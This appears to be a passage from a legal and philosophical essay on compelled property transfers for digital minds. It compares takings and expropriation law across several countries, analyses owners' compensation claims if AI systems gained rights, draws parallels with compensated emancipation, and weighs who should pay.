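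The argument over nil compensation is about whether a past wrong can reduce what the present owner is due. AFRA (2026), a land-rights group, told the court in July that the constitution expressly requires redistribution and restitution, and that one way to achieve them is to expropriate land for people dispossessed by colonialism and apartheid. An owner could answer that this puts the cost of a national injustice on whoever holds the land today. The University of Cape Town's *Does the New Expropriation Act 13 of 2024 address Historical Inequalities* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act does too little to correct past injustices.

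Neither side's argument transfers easily to digital minds. Nobody took land from them, so their claim could not rest on restitution. They would have to rely on the wider terms of section 25, which include reforms "to bring about equitable access" to natural resources, but the drafters wrote those words with South Africans in mind.

### Japan after the war

In 1946, under Allied occupation, Japan began one of the largest compensated land reforms ever. The government bought all the farmland that absentee landlords rented out, and most of what resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare. It then sold the land to the tenants for the same low price it had paid. Tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland in 1945 and about a tenth by 1950.

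The law capped the price of rice fields at forty times their official rental value. The government based this cap on the controlled price of rice in 1945 and did not raise it as inflation accelerated. Many landlords therefore received money that had lost most of its value. Their losses were a more severe version of the earlier example, in which cash fell behind rising land prices for two years.

Article 29 of Japan's new constitution promised just compensation, and a landlord sued for more than the state had paid for the land. In December 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the state's price. It held that just compensation was a reasonable sum based on the price that could be expected under the economic conditions of the time, though not necessarily equal to it. The judges noted that the state had controlled rents, land prices and farmland sales for years, so farmland hardly had a free market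 price.

These controls began before the reform and had other purposes, unlike the project-related price falls that American appraisers must disregard. A state that had spent a decade restricting what people could charge for electricity or computing hardware might therefore rely on the 1953 ruling to justify paying the depressed price when it took those resources to give to digital minds.

Japan did not extend this approach to ordinary projects. In 1973, the Supreme Court held that an owner whose land was taken under the expropriation statute must receive full compensation, enough to buy equivalent land nearby. Scholars have often reconciled the two rulings by treating the land reform as an exceptional measure taken during the occupation.

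### Paying more than the market price

India's 2013 land acquisition law replaced the 1894 colonial statute that applied in the cases Singh studied. Officials must start from the highest of several figures, including the circle rate used for tax and an average based on recent sales nearby. In rural areas, they multiply that figure by a factor of up to two. They then add a *solatium*, a payment for the forced nature of the sale, equal to 100% of the compensation. If the family's $400,000 farm were bare land, the family would receive $800,000 in a city and as much as $1,600,000 in the countryside, before interest.

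The supplement is much larger than the American bonuses, but like them it carries over any error in the starting figure. Buyers and sellers in India often report less than the true price to save tax. If the family's neighbours had reported half of what they paid, a doubled payment would only bring the family up to market value.

The law also limits forced sales. If the land is for a private company, 80% of the affected landowners must first consent, and for a public-private partnership, 70% must. The government needs no such consent for its own projects. If a company wanted forty farms with one owner each, 32 owners would have to agree before the state could force the other eight to sell. If it wanted only the family's farm, the family could veto the sale. This consent requirement fits the case for a liability rule unusually well, because it allows compulsion against a few holdouts but not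 against a sole owner. Several states have since exempted broad groups of projects from it.

In India, state laws cap how much farmland one person may hold and let the government take the excess for people with little or no land. Article 31A of the constitution shields these laws from some challenges and guarantees market value only for land within the cap that the owner personally farms. Owners have usually received much less than market value for the rest. If the state took the same land for a factory, the owner could receive several times its market value.

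Australia's High Court dealt with a different kind of loss in *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), known as the Timber Creek case. Between 1980 and 1996, the territory's government granted land and built public works in a small remote town, which damaged or ended the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples over about 127 hectares. Native title is a group's right to land under its own traditional laws. The group cannot sell it on the open market, so it had no market price.

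The judges separated economic loss from cultural loss. They set the economic loss at A$320,250 plus A$910,100 in interest. The A$320,250 was half the value of full ownership, because the group had not held exclusive rights. For cultural loss, they upheld an award of A$1.3 million, about twice the market value of full ownership. This covered damage to the group's spiritual connection with the land, including effects on sacred sites and later generations. The High Court assessed the sum by asking what the Australian community would regard as appropriate, fair or just, not by applying a formula.

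Lee objects to percentage bonuses because they tie the price of attachment to market value. *Griffiths* shows that a court can price attachment without that tie. However, awards under its method are hard to predict and depend on detailed evidence about a shared way of life. The method also comes from a native title statute, so an Australian farming family that had worked its land for a century could not claim an equivalent sum.

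### When the aim lowers the payment

| System | Purpose allowed | Measure of payment | Non-market loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Public interest, including social justice between private people | Reasonably related to value; less than market value in a genuine reform | No general right; loss of livelihood can count |
| Britain, 2024 Act (price changes not in force) | Sale of the landlord's interest to leaseholders | Market value of that interest, with ground rent capped and no marriage value | None |
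| Germany, Article 14 | Public good, as defined by statute | Fair balance; usually market value | Some financial losses, but not attachment |
| Germany, Article 15 | Collective ownership of land, resources and means of production | Fair balance; probably below market value | Not settled |
| South Africa | Public purpose or public interest, including land reform | Just and equitable; nil for some land under an Act not yet in force | No fixed sum |
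| Japan's land reform | Transfer of farmland to tenants | Reasonable sum under price controls | None |
| India, 2013 law | Listed public purposes, with consent for private projects | Two to four times the assessed land value | 100% solatium, plus resettlement aid |
| Australia, native title | Acts that damage or end native title | Just terms, based on the value of the rights lost | Separate award for cultural loss |

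South Africa would most openly let a redistributive aim lower the payment, because its constitution lists the purpose of the taking as a factor in setting compensation. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows lower payment, but only as part of a wider reform, such as Britain's leasehold laws. Article 15 of Germany's constitution probably would too, though it is untested. A 1953 Japanese ruling allowed lower payment in unusual conditions, and India allows it under its land-ceiling laws. India's 2013 land acquisition law and Australia's native title law instead increase the owner's payment.

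When courts in these systems have cut the price, they have relied on what the recipients had already paid, what the owner had failed to do with the land, an earlier injustice, or the collapse of an old political order. None has cut it merely because the recipients would get more out of the property. The first reason could apply to digital minds if they had improved someone else's property. Suppose a group of them had rented an old data centre for twenty years and paid to replace its cooling and power systems, raising its value from $400,000 to $1,000,000. A legislature that followed *James* could let them buy the building for about $400,000, on the ground that they had already paid for the rest.

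## What if the property taken is the digital mind itself?

The minds that rented the old data centre could make contracts and keep what they earned. No AI system can do that today, and Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them. If a legislature gave an AI system rights, its owner would lose some or all of an asset and might demand just compensation. Little legal scholarship appears to address such a claim directly. The closest guidance comes from takings cases about raisins, union organisers and banned gun parts.

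### What the owner would lose

An AI company may own the chips that run a system, the software around it and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system behaves. The chips are personal property, meaning property other than land. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The case concerned a federal rule that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government.

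Weights are harder to classify. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret, and the Court held in *Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. A developer could therefore probably claim compensation for secret weights. It would have a much weaker claim for weights it had published, because a copy that anyone can download for free has almost no market price.

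If the law released a digital mind, customers who lost its services would probably receive no compensation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government took over airport security, and a screening company lost its contracts with airlines. A federal appeals court found no taking, because the new rules were aimed at the airlines' duty to provide security, not at the contracts. A business that relied on someone else's digital mind would be in a similar position.

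### Taking a thing or restricting its use

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court asked whether the government had physically taken property "for itself or someone else", or had only restricted what owners could do with it. It held that the rule was a physical taking because it gave outsiders a right to enter land that the growers could otherwise have closed to them. The government must always pay for a physical taking, so the short length of the visits affected only the amount it owed.

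For most restrictions on use, judges instead apply the three-factor test from *Penn Central*, the 1978 case about the tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh the restriction's economic impact, the owner's investment expectations and the character of the government's action. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges compare what the owner lost with what the owner kept, looking at the property as a whole. The terminal's owner could still run trains and rent out offices, and the city let it transfer its unused building rights to other sites.

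It is unclear what "the property as a whole" would mean for software. Suppose a company runs 1,000 digital minds from the same weights, and a new law stops it from using ten of them. The company has lost all the value of ten minds, but only 1% of the value of the thousand. In a 2017 case about land, the Supreme Court said that what counts as the whole property should reflect reasonable expectations about it, a test that could support either calculation.

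### Property that the law stops recognising

Owners have also sued after the government banned something they already had. In 2018, after a gunman killed 58 people, the federal firearms agency classified bump stocks as machine guns. These devices let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like an automatic one. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

The U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears compensation claims against the federal government, dismissed the owners' case in 2019. It relied on the police power, the government's general power to protect the public, which lets the government get rid of contraband without paying. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021, but on the ground that the owners' title already contained a limit, so they had no established right to keep the devices (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021). Federal law had long banned most machine guns, and the owners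 had no right to be free from a valid interpretation of that ban.

In 2024, however, the Supreme Court held that bump stocks were not machine guns, and the owners' case reopened. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), the Court of Federal Claims let a manufacturer pursue compensation for more than 85,000 destroyed devices, which it valued at $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. The judge also allowed a claim for patents that the company said the rule had made useless. The court ruled only that the claims are plausible enough to continue, and it has not awarded any money.

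Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had already taken a narrower view of owners' rights in *Maryland Shall Issue, Incorporated v. Hogan* (2020), when it upheld a state ban on possessing similar devices. It held that the rule requiring payment when a regulation destroys all of a property's economic value applies only to land. The Court of Federal Claims later extended that rule to patents. The Fourth Circuit also stressed that owners did not have to give their devices to the government or a third party, in a passage quoted by Inverse Condemnation (2020). Judge Julius Richardson dissented because Maryland made owners "physically dispossess themselves — or face imprisonment", as Courthouse News reports.

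A legislature could apply the appeals court's 2021 argument to digital minds by declaring that nobody can own a mind, so a company that thought it owned one has lost nothing. But courts usually look to existing law to decide what counts as property. Existing law treats AI systems as ordinary property, and some states expressly deny them personhood, so a declaration that they were never property would be hard to defend. If a court later rejected it, the state might owe compensation for minds it had already released, much as the government may now have to pay for bump stocks that no longer exist.

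### A ban on deletion

A law against deleting digital minds would restrict their owners without giving the minds to anyone else, so judges would probably apply the *Penn Central* test. Suppose a system is worth $10,000,000 and storing its weights costs $2,000 a year. At a 5% interest rate, storing them forever would cost the equivalent of $40,000 today, or 0.4% of the system's value. The owner could also keep using the system, so a claim for compensation would almost certainly fail.

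The ban would cost more if it also prevented retraining. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is much less valuable than a replacement with 80% overlap. A company that could not correct the first system might have to store it and pay to develop another. But the company would still own the hardware and could run the replacement on it.

The company's claim could become stronger if the law also recognised the mind as a person. The company would then have to keep someone else's weights on its servers, much like having to host the cable equipment that the Supreme Court treated as a permanent physical occupation. The government could answer that the company had invited the mind in by creating it. In 1992, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by owners of a mobile home park who could not choose their tenants or set their rents, but those owners could still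 evict the tenants to use the land for something else. A company that could move the weights to a public archive would similarly be able to stop hosting them. Even if the company won, it might receive only about $40,000.

### A duty to supply computing power

While a digital mind remained its owner's property, a duty to keep it running would resemble the duty to feed an animal. Animal cruelty laws impose that duty, and the state does not pay for the food. But if the mind had its own legal right to use the company's servers, *Cedar Point* would be the closer precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court found a taking even though union organisers could spend at most 360 hours a year on a farm. If a server earns $10 an hour, a digital mind's use of it would cost the company $3,600 for 360 hours, or $87,600 for a full year. To apply *Cedar Point*, a judge would have to accept that running software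 on a machine is a physical use of it, which seems reasonable if nobody else can use the machine at the same time.

Oddly, the owner's claim to payment grows stronger as the law more fully recognises the mind as separate from its owner.

A state might avoid paying compensation by letting a company create a digital mind only if the company agrees to support digital minds. The Supreme Court lets governments attach conditions to building permits if the conditions serve a legitimate interest connected with the project and are roughly proportional to its effects. A duty to support the mind the company wants to create would probably pass this test, but a duty to support minds created by its competitors probably would not. The company could object that it needs no special benefit from the state to write software. The raisin growers won on a similar point, because the government could not make them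 give up some raisins as a condition of selling the rest.

The law could instead require the company to pay for computing power from any supplier, without giving the mind a right to particular machines. Immigration officials once forced two airlines to house, support and guard passengers who had arrived without entry documents and then sought asylum. An appeals court let the airlines seek their money back because the regulation behind the demand was unlawful and the government had saved the money the airlines spent. A company ordered to support a digital mind under a valid statute could not make the same argument.

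### Full release from ownership

If the law released a digital mind completely, the company could no longer sell it, copy it or tell it what to do. The company would argue that the government had taken the mind for "someone else", namely the mind itself. The government would reply that, as in Maryland, nobody had received the property, because it had stopped being property. The company would probably have the better argument. The Court of Federal Claims has rejected the idea that an order to surrender or destroy personal property cannot be a physical taking. If the mind left with a copy of its weights, it would also take the company's trade secrets.

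The government would then owe the company the mind's market value, without deducting any loss in value caused by the release itself. The mind would receive nothing for its past work, because the Takings Clause requires compensation only for owners.

In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI companies could receive a share of their creations' earnings. They propose this to preserve the incentive to build advanced systems, not as a theory of takings. Used as compensation for a taking, the share would make the mind pay for its own release, perhaps indefinitely. Suppose a mind worth $10,000,000 earns $2,000,000 a year and gives its former owner 20%, or $400,000. Without interest, it would pay off its price in 25 years. At 5% interest, it would never pay it off, because the first year's interest alone would be $500,000.

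### Payments to slave owners

Owners also demanded payment when governments abolished slavery. The comparison concerns only the owners' claims and does not equate AI systems with enslaved people, who were unquestionably persons and whom the law wronged by treating them as property.

Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 provided £20 million to compensate slave owners, roughly 40% of the government's annual spending. The Act freed around 800,000 people, so owners received an average of about £25 per person freed. The freed people received nothing. Most also had to work for their former owners without pay for much of each week, as "apprentices", until 1838, so their unpaid work helped compensate the owners too.

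In April 1862, the US Congress abolished slavery in the District of Columbia. Three commissioners valued each owner's claim, and total compensation could not exceed $300 for each person held, according to Teaching American History's *District of Columbia Emancipation Act*. Owners had to swear loyalty to the Union. The commissioners approved about 930 petitions covering 2,989 people, so the most the government could owe was $896,700. Freed people could receive up to $100, but only if they left the country, according to the National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*. Mitchell calls this the only compensated emancipation in American history in *I Held George Washington's Horse*.

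Elsewhere in the country, former owners never received such payments. The Heritage Foundation's *The Public Debt Clause* says that people widely understood emancipation by the government to be a taking that required compensation. Congress estimated the cost at $1.6 billion to $2 billion, or about half the value of all property in the South, according to Law & Liberty's *Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment and Compensation for Emancipation of Slaves*. Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, voided "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave," even in Kentucky and Maryland, which had stayed in the Union.

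An ordinary statute could not have removed a right that the Fifth Amendment guaranteed. Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment also prevented courts from ruling for any former owner. As Law & Liberty points out, such a ruling would have required reaffirming the principle of *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that treated enslaved people as property. A Congress that wanted to release digital minds without paying their owners or facing years of lawsuits might also need a constitutional amendment.

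### Did payment buy reform or reward a wrong?

The case for paying is that owners with political power can delay abolition, and the people they own suffer from the delay. Slave owners were influential in the British Parliament, and paying them £20 million made the 1833 Act easier to pass. Salib and Goldstein observe that systems of unfree labour can last a long time because their profits go to a concentrated interest group while their costs are spread widely. AI companies might oppose rights for digital minds less fiercely if they expected compensation. A company that expected none might delete a system before the law changed, or avoid research that could show the system was conscious.

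But offering payment does not always secure consent. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would gradually abolish slavery, and none accepted. In the District of Columbia, Congress didn't need the owners' consent because it governed the District directly.

The opposing argument is that the owners had no rightful claim. Someone who buys a stolen painting, even in good faith, must normally return it to its true owner, who owes them nothing. Enslaved people had a much stronger claim against those who held them than a painting's owner has against its buyer, so if anyone deserved payment, the enslaved people did. The Heritage Foundation reports that Congress regarded compensation as an immoral reward for slave owners.

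This argument is right about what slave owners deserved, but it does not rule out paying them if that was the only way to end slavery sooner. A government that pays for this reason can say so, without calling the payment just compensation, and can also pay the people it frees. The moral objection is less clear-cut for digital minds, because slave owners knew they were holding human beings, whereas a company that trains an AI system today may have no reliable way to find out whether it has created a mind.

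### When the owner acquired the system

The law already treats owners differently according to what they could expect when they acquired or disclosed something. In *Monsanto*, the company had a strong claim over data it gave the government between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality. It had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules. The 1862 Act refused payment for anyone an owner brought into the District after the Act passed. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that buying property after a restriction takes effect does not automatically defeat a takings claim. But it can weaken the owner's argument about expectations.

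Suppose a system is worth $10,000,000 to a buyer who expects to keep it. A company has the strongest claim to compensation if it paid this price before anyone had good reason to think the system was a mind. Later, evidence of consciousness appears, and buyers see a 30% chance that the state will soon release the system without paying. If buyers care only about the average outcome, the price falls to $7,000,000. A company that buys at this point gets a discount for the risk, and would make $3,000,000 if the state paid the full $10,000,000. Its claim would be weaker still if it bought after the legislature announced that it would release such systems without payment.

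When Congress banned new machine guns in 1986, it protected existing owners by exempting guns they already lawfully owned. According to the Court of Federal Claims, Congress did this partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation. The same exemption for digital minds would save the state money, but it would leave every existing mind in private ownership.

Making payment depend on what each owner knew would also reward ignorance. A company that tested its systems for signs of consciousness would have a weaker claim than a competitor that never looked. A public cut-off date would avoid this problem, but it would need to fall no later than the day the legislature announced the plan. Otherwise, companies could copy their systems before the cut-off and claim for every copy. At the District's limit of $300 each, a company that made a million copies could claim up to $300 million.

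## Who would pay, and could humans as a group be made whole?

The Fifth Amendment entitles an owner to just compensation but does not specify who must pay. A farm family whose land is taken has little reason to care whether the money comes from taxpayers or from the project that will use the land. But the source matters a great deal for humans as a group, because a payment from one human to another leaves the group no richer.

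### Who pays today

Taxpayers normally pay when the government takes land for a road or a school. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said that compensation keeps the government from making a few people bear burdens that should fall on "the public as a whole". If digital minds are not part of the public, this reasoning fits a site for them much less well than a road that taxpayers will drive on, because taxpayers would be paying for someone else's benefit.

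A city that uses its legal power to condemn land for a private developer can require the developer to reimburse it for the cost.

Governments can also charge nearby owners who benefit. American cities often do this through special assessments, for instance on the properties along a new sewer. Israel does it by withholding part of the payment, as Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky (2015) explain in *Is the Government Fiscally Blind?* A local government may take up to 40% of a parcel for a road, park or school without paying, on the theory that the new amenity makes the rest more valuable. If it takes 45%, it pays for 5%. But an owner who loses 40% of a $1,000,000 parcel breaks even only if the remaining land rises from $600,000 to $1,000,000, or by 67%. A site for digital minds might bring its neighbours a better power supply, but it would seldom raise their land values that much.

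### The pipeline company and the ranchers

Some private companies can condemn land themselves, and they pay for it. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 required federal approval for interstate pipelines but gave companies no way to force a sale, and some states would not let out-of-state companies condemn land. So in 1947 Congress let any company with a federal certificate condemn the land it could not buy, but did not specify how much the company must pay.

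That omission led to *Hoffmann v. WBI Energy Transmission*. WBI wanted to build about 12 miles of gas pipeline in McKenzie County, North Dakota. It needed easements, which are rights to run the pipe across other people's land. It bought most of them, but a group of ranch owners refused its offers. In April 2018, WBI began condemning easements across their land.

The two sides first disagreed about how to value the easements. WBI wanted to pay only the amount by which the pipeline reduced the land's market value. The owners wanted to count the prices of similar easements, which they had often sold to oil companies that had no power to condemn, according to the Institute for Justice's *Brief for Petitioners*. A federal judge allowed the owners' evidence under North Dakota law, and the parties soon settled on a price.

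They left open who would pay the owners' lawyers. North Dakota's courts can make the taker pay, and in 2024 the judge awarded the owners $383,375.76 in fees and expenses. WBI had argued that it owed at most $220,625.52, if anything.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the fee award in March 2025. Its opinion, reprinted in the Eighth Circuit's *Appendix* (2025), starts from the rule that just compensation covers the property but not what the owner spends trying to keep it, so the federal government would have owed no fees if it had taken the land itself. The judges held that Congress had given WBI the same power with the same obligations. They acknowledged that charging a private company costs the Treasury nothing, but said that argument should be made to Congress.

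Four other appeals courts had instead used state law to set compensation under the Act, according to *Hoffman v. WBI Energy Transmission, Inc* (2026), the order in which the Supreme Court agreed to settle the disagreement. Twelve states supported the owners in the North Dakota Office of Attorney General's *Brief of North Dakota* (2025). The federal government supported WBI, arguing in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* that owners who can recover their fees have a reason to prolong a dispute, and that a state could require so much compensation that nobody would build pipelines.

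The Supreme Court heard the case on November 9, 2026. The owners' lawyer argued that federal immunity from state compensation rules protects the government, and that Congress had never extended it to private companies. Chief Justice John Roberts answered, "I don't understand why this isn't an easy case." He thought it more efficient for a private developer to get land on the government's terms. Justice Thomas, who usually favours property owners, also sounded doubtful. Reason's *Supreme Court seems skeptical of property owners in natural gas pipeline case* (2026) predicted that the owners would lose. No ruling had been reported by early December. Prairie Public's *US Supreme Court to hear North Dakota property rights case* (2026) expected a ruling three to six months after the argument, between February and May 2027.

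If WBI wins, owners in Pennsylvania and Ohio will also lose extra payments that state law now gives them when an interstate pipeline takes their land, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Supreme Court* (2026). The same reasoning would probably apply if Congress gave a company the power to condemn land for digital minds. The company would then owe only market value, with no legal fees, even in a state whose law adds a bonus for homes or farmland. Congress could avoid this by specifying a higher measure of compensation. The General Bridge Act, for example, requires payment under the law of the state where the land lies.

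A private company may also pass the cost on. Bloomberg Law's *FERC Natural Gas Pipeline Cost Orders Challenged by Utilities* (2025) reports that a group of municipal utilities challenged how federal regulators had let a pipeline company allocate a project's costs. If a pipeline company can recover what it pays for land through its rates, the people who buy the gas end up paying the landowners.

### A thousand farms

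Suppose a programme for digital minds takes 1,000 farms like the one in the earlier example. Together they have a market value of $400 million, are worth $520 million to their owners, and are worth $2 billion to the project. Assume for now that the project's money belongs to the digital minds and that nobody else gains or loses. The table shows each group's gain or loss in millions of dollars:

| Who pays the owners | Owners | Human taxpayers | Humans as a group | Project |
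|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers pay $520 million | 0 | −520 | −520 | +2,000 |
| Taxpayers pay $400 million | −120 | −400 | −520 | +2,000 |
| Project pays $400 million | −120 | 0 | −120 | +1,600 |
| Project pays $400 million, taxpayers add a 25% bonus | −20 | −100 | −120 | +1,600 |
| Project pays $520 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1,480 |
| Project pays $600 million | +80 | 0 | +80 | +1,400 |

If taxpayers fund the programme, humans lose land worth $520 million and receive nothing from outside. Paying the owners more only moves the loss from them to the taxpayers. The fourth row shows the same thing on a smaller scale, because a bonus from taxpayers makes the owners better off without helping humans as a group. In every row:

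humans' gain or loss = money from outside − $520 million

At $600 million, humans come out $80 million ahead, though that is only about 5% of the $1.48 billion that the transfer creates.

It is not always obvious what counts as money from outside. The $600 million counts if the minds earned it by selling their work to people, because the buyers presumably received something worth at least what they paid. It doesn't count if it came from a government grant or human donors. If the project could raise its prices because its customers had no alternative, some of the money would come from them, as it can with a pipeline.

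If human shareholders own the project and the $2 billion is profit, the shareholders receive whatever the landowners do not, so humans gain the full $1.48 billion. That would be ordinary development rather than a transfer to digital minds. If the $2 billion is instead the value of good lives for the minds, which nobody pays for, and the shareholders fund the purchase, humans lose $520 million, just as they would if taxpayers had paid.

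Humans as a group benefit from the money only when someone spends it on things that digital minds own or produce, such as new medicines. If the families used their payments to buy other farms from other people, the sellers would hold the cash, and humans would still own 1,000 fewer farms than before. This hardly matters for 1,000 farms in a large country. But if a programme took most of a region's farmland, the remaining farms would become more expensive, and a payment based on the old prices would buy less than the families had lost.

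The assumption that nobody else gains or loses is also unrealistic. Farm workers could lose their jobs and tenants could lose their homes, so humans as a group might need more than $520 million. But the project might also give people cheaper power or free research. These benefits would count towards the total, though they might go to people who had lost nothing.

### Does having to pay restrain governments?

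Many economists defend compensation as a restraint on the state. In 1984, Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro argued that governments suffer from "fiscal illusion", meaning that officials count only the costs in their budget. An official who can take a farm for nothing counts the benefit of the project but not the loss to the family that owned the farm.

Richard Posner adds that free land would distort how governments build. Suppose a city can put up a car park with several floors for $3 million on land worth $1 million, or a flat one for $1 million on land worth $4 million. The first costs society $4 million and the second $5 million. A city that got its land for free would choose the flat one, because it would pay $1 million instead of $3 million. Compensation removes that incentive, but it can also lead owners to build too much on land that the state is likely to take, because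 they expect the state to pay for the buildings.

Bell and Parchomovsky call compensation the only meaningful limit left on eminent domain, since courts read "public use" so broadly. But the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that officials respond to votes, not to money as such. On this view, compensation moves the cost of a taking from owners to taxpayers, and it deters officials only if taxpayers would punish them for it. Chang later studied officials' motives and found that political interests mattered more than keeping compensation low.

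The drop in New York City's takings for economic development after *Kelo* fits Levinson's view, because the ruling was unpopular. In the surveys that Levine-Schnur and Wagner cite, 80–90% of respondents disagreed with it. The effect of compensation itself is harder to isolate. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that American governments faced political pressure to take less property while their duty to compensate was growing.

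Israel's rules allow a cleaner test of whether officials limit takings to save money, because governments there could take up to 40% of a parcel without paying. Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky collected data on 3,140 takings in Tel Aviv from 1990 to 2014, about 97% of the city's takings for local purposes. If officials wanted to save money, many takings should have stopped just short of 40%. In June 2001, Israel's Supreme Court unexpectedly created a second threshold by ordering full payment when a government takes a whole parcel. Taking 99% of a $1,000,000 parcel then cost $590,000, while taking all of it cost $1,000,000, so a city could save $410,000 by leaving the owner a useless strip.

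Officials did neither. Only 3% of takings covered between 35% and 45% of a parcel. Most of the smaller ones covered around 25% or less, and nearly half of all takings covered the whole parcel. In the version Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky published in 2016, the share of whole-parcel takings fell briefly after the ruling, then rose above its earlier level. They conclude that planning needs and fairness largely shape how the city takes land.

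The study is strong evidence that officials do not adjust every taking to save money, but weaker evidence about what would happen if all land were free. A city that needs a whole plot for a school cannot easily use only 40% of it to save money. The study also measured how much of each parcel the city took, not how many projects it abandoned because of the cost. A duty to pay may still stop some large projects, even if it does not affect where officials draw their boundaries.

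Payment would restrain a super-beneficiary even less. Having to pay stops only takers who value the land at less than its price. A taker that values each farm at $2,000,000 will pay $400,000, $600,000 or even $1,900,000 for it, and will do the same for the next project. Paying more would give humans a larger share of the gain, but it would not limit how much land passed to digital minds. A legislature that wanted a limit would have to set one directly, for instance by capping the farmland the programme could take.

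Voters might not limit the takings either. Taxpayers would have a reason to oppose the programme if they funded it, but if the project paid for everything, most of them would lose nothing, and the 1,000 families would have few votes. Having the project pay would best protect humans' wealth, but it could also weaken political resistance to further takings.

### What to require of the payer

A transfer compensates both each owner and humans as a group only if every owner receives at least their own reserve price and the money comes from a non-human source. If taxpayers pay every family $520,000, each owner is compensated but humans as a group are not. Payment from a non-human source can still leave some owners short. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 families would accept $420,000 and the other half want $620,000. If the project pays $600,000 for every farm, humans as a group gain $80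 million, but 500 families are each $20,000 short.

The project would therefore have to pay the more attached families more than the others, or pay everyone at least $620,000. It should also cover the owners' legal costs, since a family that receives its reserve price and then pays a lawyer $20,000 has lost $20,000. If *Hoffmann* goes as expected, Congress would have to write both duties into the statute, because a federal court would not add them. The statute should also bar the project from funding its payments with public subsidies or higher charges to captive customers.

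Digital minds that had no money yet could borrow it. If taxpayers advanced the $520 million at 5% interest, the minds would owe $26 million a year in interest, or $26,000 per farm. Humans would be fully compensated only if the minds repaid the whole debt with interest. The state could hold a mortgage on the sites in case they defaulted, but land covered in obsolete servers might be worth less than the farms had been.

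Some minds might never earn enough to repay such a loan, however good their lives were. A legislature could still decide to give them the land and have taxpayers pay the owners in full. Each family would be compensated, but humans as a group would have given away $520 million.

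## Does payment make a compulsory transfer permissible?

Suppose the project pays each of the 1,000 farm families its own reserve price, covers their legal costs, and uses money its digital minds earned by selling their work. No family is poorer, and neither are humans as a group. But nobody asked the families whether they would sell, and some would have bargained for more. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether paying owners entitles the state to take their property without their consent.

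### Rights as limits on what others may do

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treats rights as "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would follow. People often accept a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. Nozick argues that society can't justify imposing a loss on one person for another's larger gain in the same way, because no single being both bears the loss and enjoys the gain. On this view, taking the farm uses the family for others' benefit, and it doesn't matter how much more a digital mind would get from the farm than the family does.

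Payment complicates the argument, because a family that receives full compensation has arguably sacrificed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick is inconsistent about whether payment can replace consent. In a chapter on risk, he lets people cross some of each other's boundaries without consent if they pay, which is a liability rule. In a later chapter on distributive justice, he describes ownership as the right to decide what happens to a thing, which is a property rule. Even in the chapter on risk, he warns that letting people cross boundaries for a price "embodies the use of persons as means". Money can make up for the family's loss of welfare, but not for having the decision made by someone else.

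Nozick also objects that full compensation leaves the taker with the whole gain from the exchange, which is $1,480,000 for the farm. He sees no reason why every exchange should happen at the price that suits the buyer best. The state could instead pay what the two sides would have agreed on, but the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate. This objection is strong when the project needs one farm, but weaker when it needs a thousand and has to deal with holdouts.

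However, Nozick's view might permit compulsory transfers to digital minds. He imagines a scale of moral status on which it is wrong to sacrifice humans for each other but permissible to sacrifice them for higher beings. Nearly all our moral judgments fit this theory as well as they fit absolute rights, because humans have never met such beings. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Its interests count for more than a human's even when its gain is the same. Nozick's constraints rule out justifying a transfer by the recipient's greater gain, but not by its higher moral status. Many people, including some philosophers, deny that any being can have a higher moral status than a human.

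Severe suffering might also matter more than extra pleasure. Nozick asks whether it would be wrong to cause one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from agony, and suggests the constraint may be weaker in such cases. If digital minds were suffering and only the farm's power supply could relieve them, a follower of Nozick might accept a taking they would reject if the minds were already content.

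### Forced exchange for mutual gain

Epstein (1985), in *Takings*, accepts more compulsion than Nozick does, but on stricter terms than American courts apply. A later lecture, *Takings, Givings and Bargains* (2004), starts from a problem in John Locke's theory of government, which says that nobody should have to give up property without consenting but then counts a majority's consent as enough. Requiring every owner's consent would prevent some collective projects, but a majority that can consent for everyone can exploit the rest. Epstein therefore replaces consent with just compensation. The state may force an exchange if it leaves the owner at least as well off and if the surplus goes into something the whole public shares, such as a road, so that the owner gains too.

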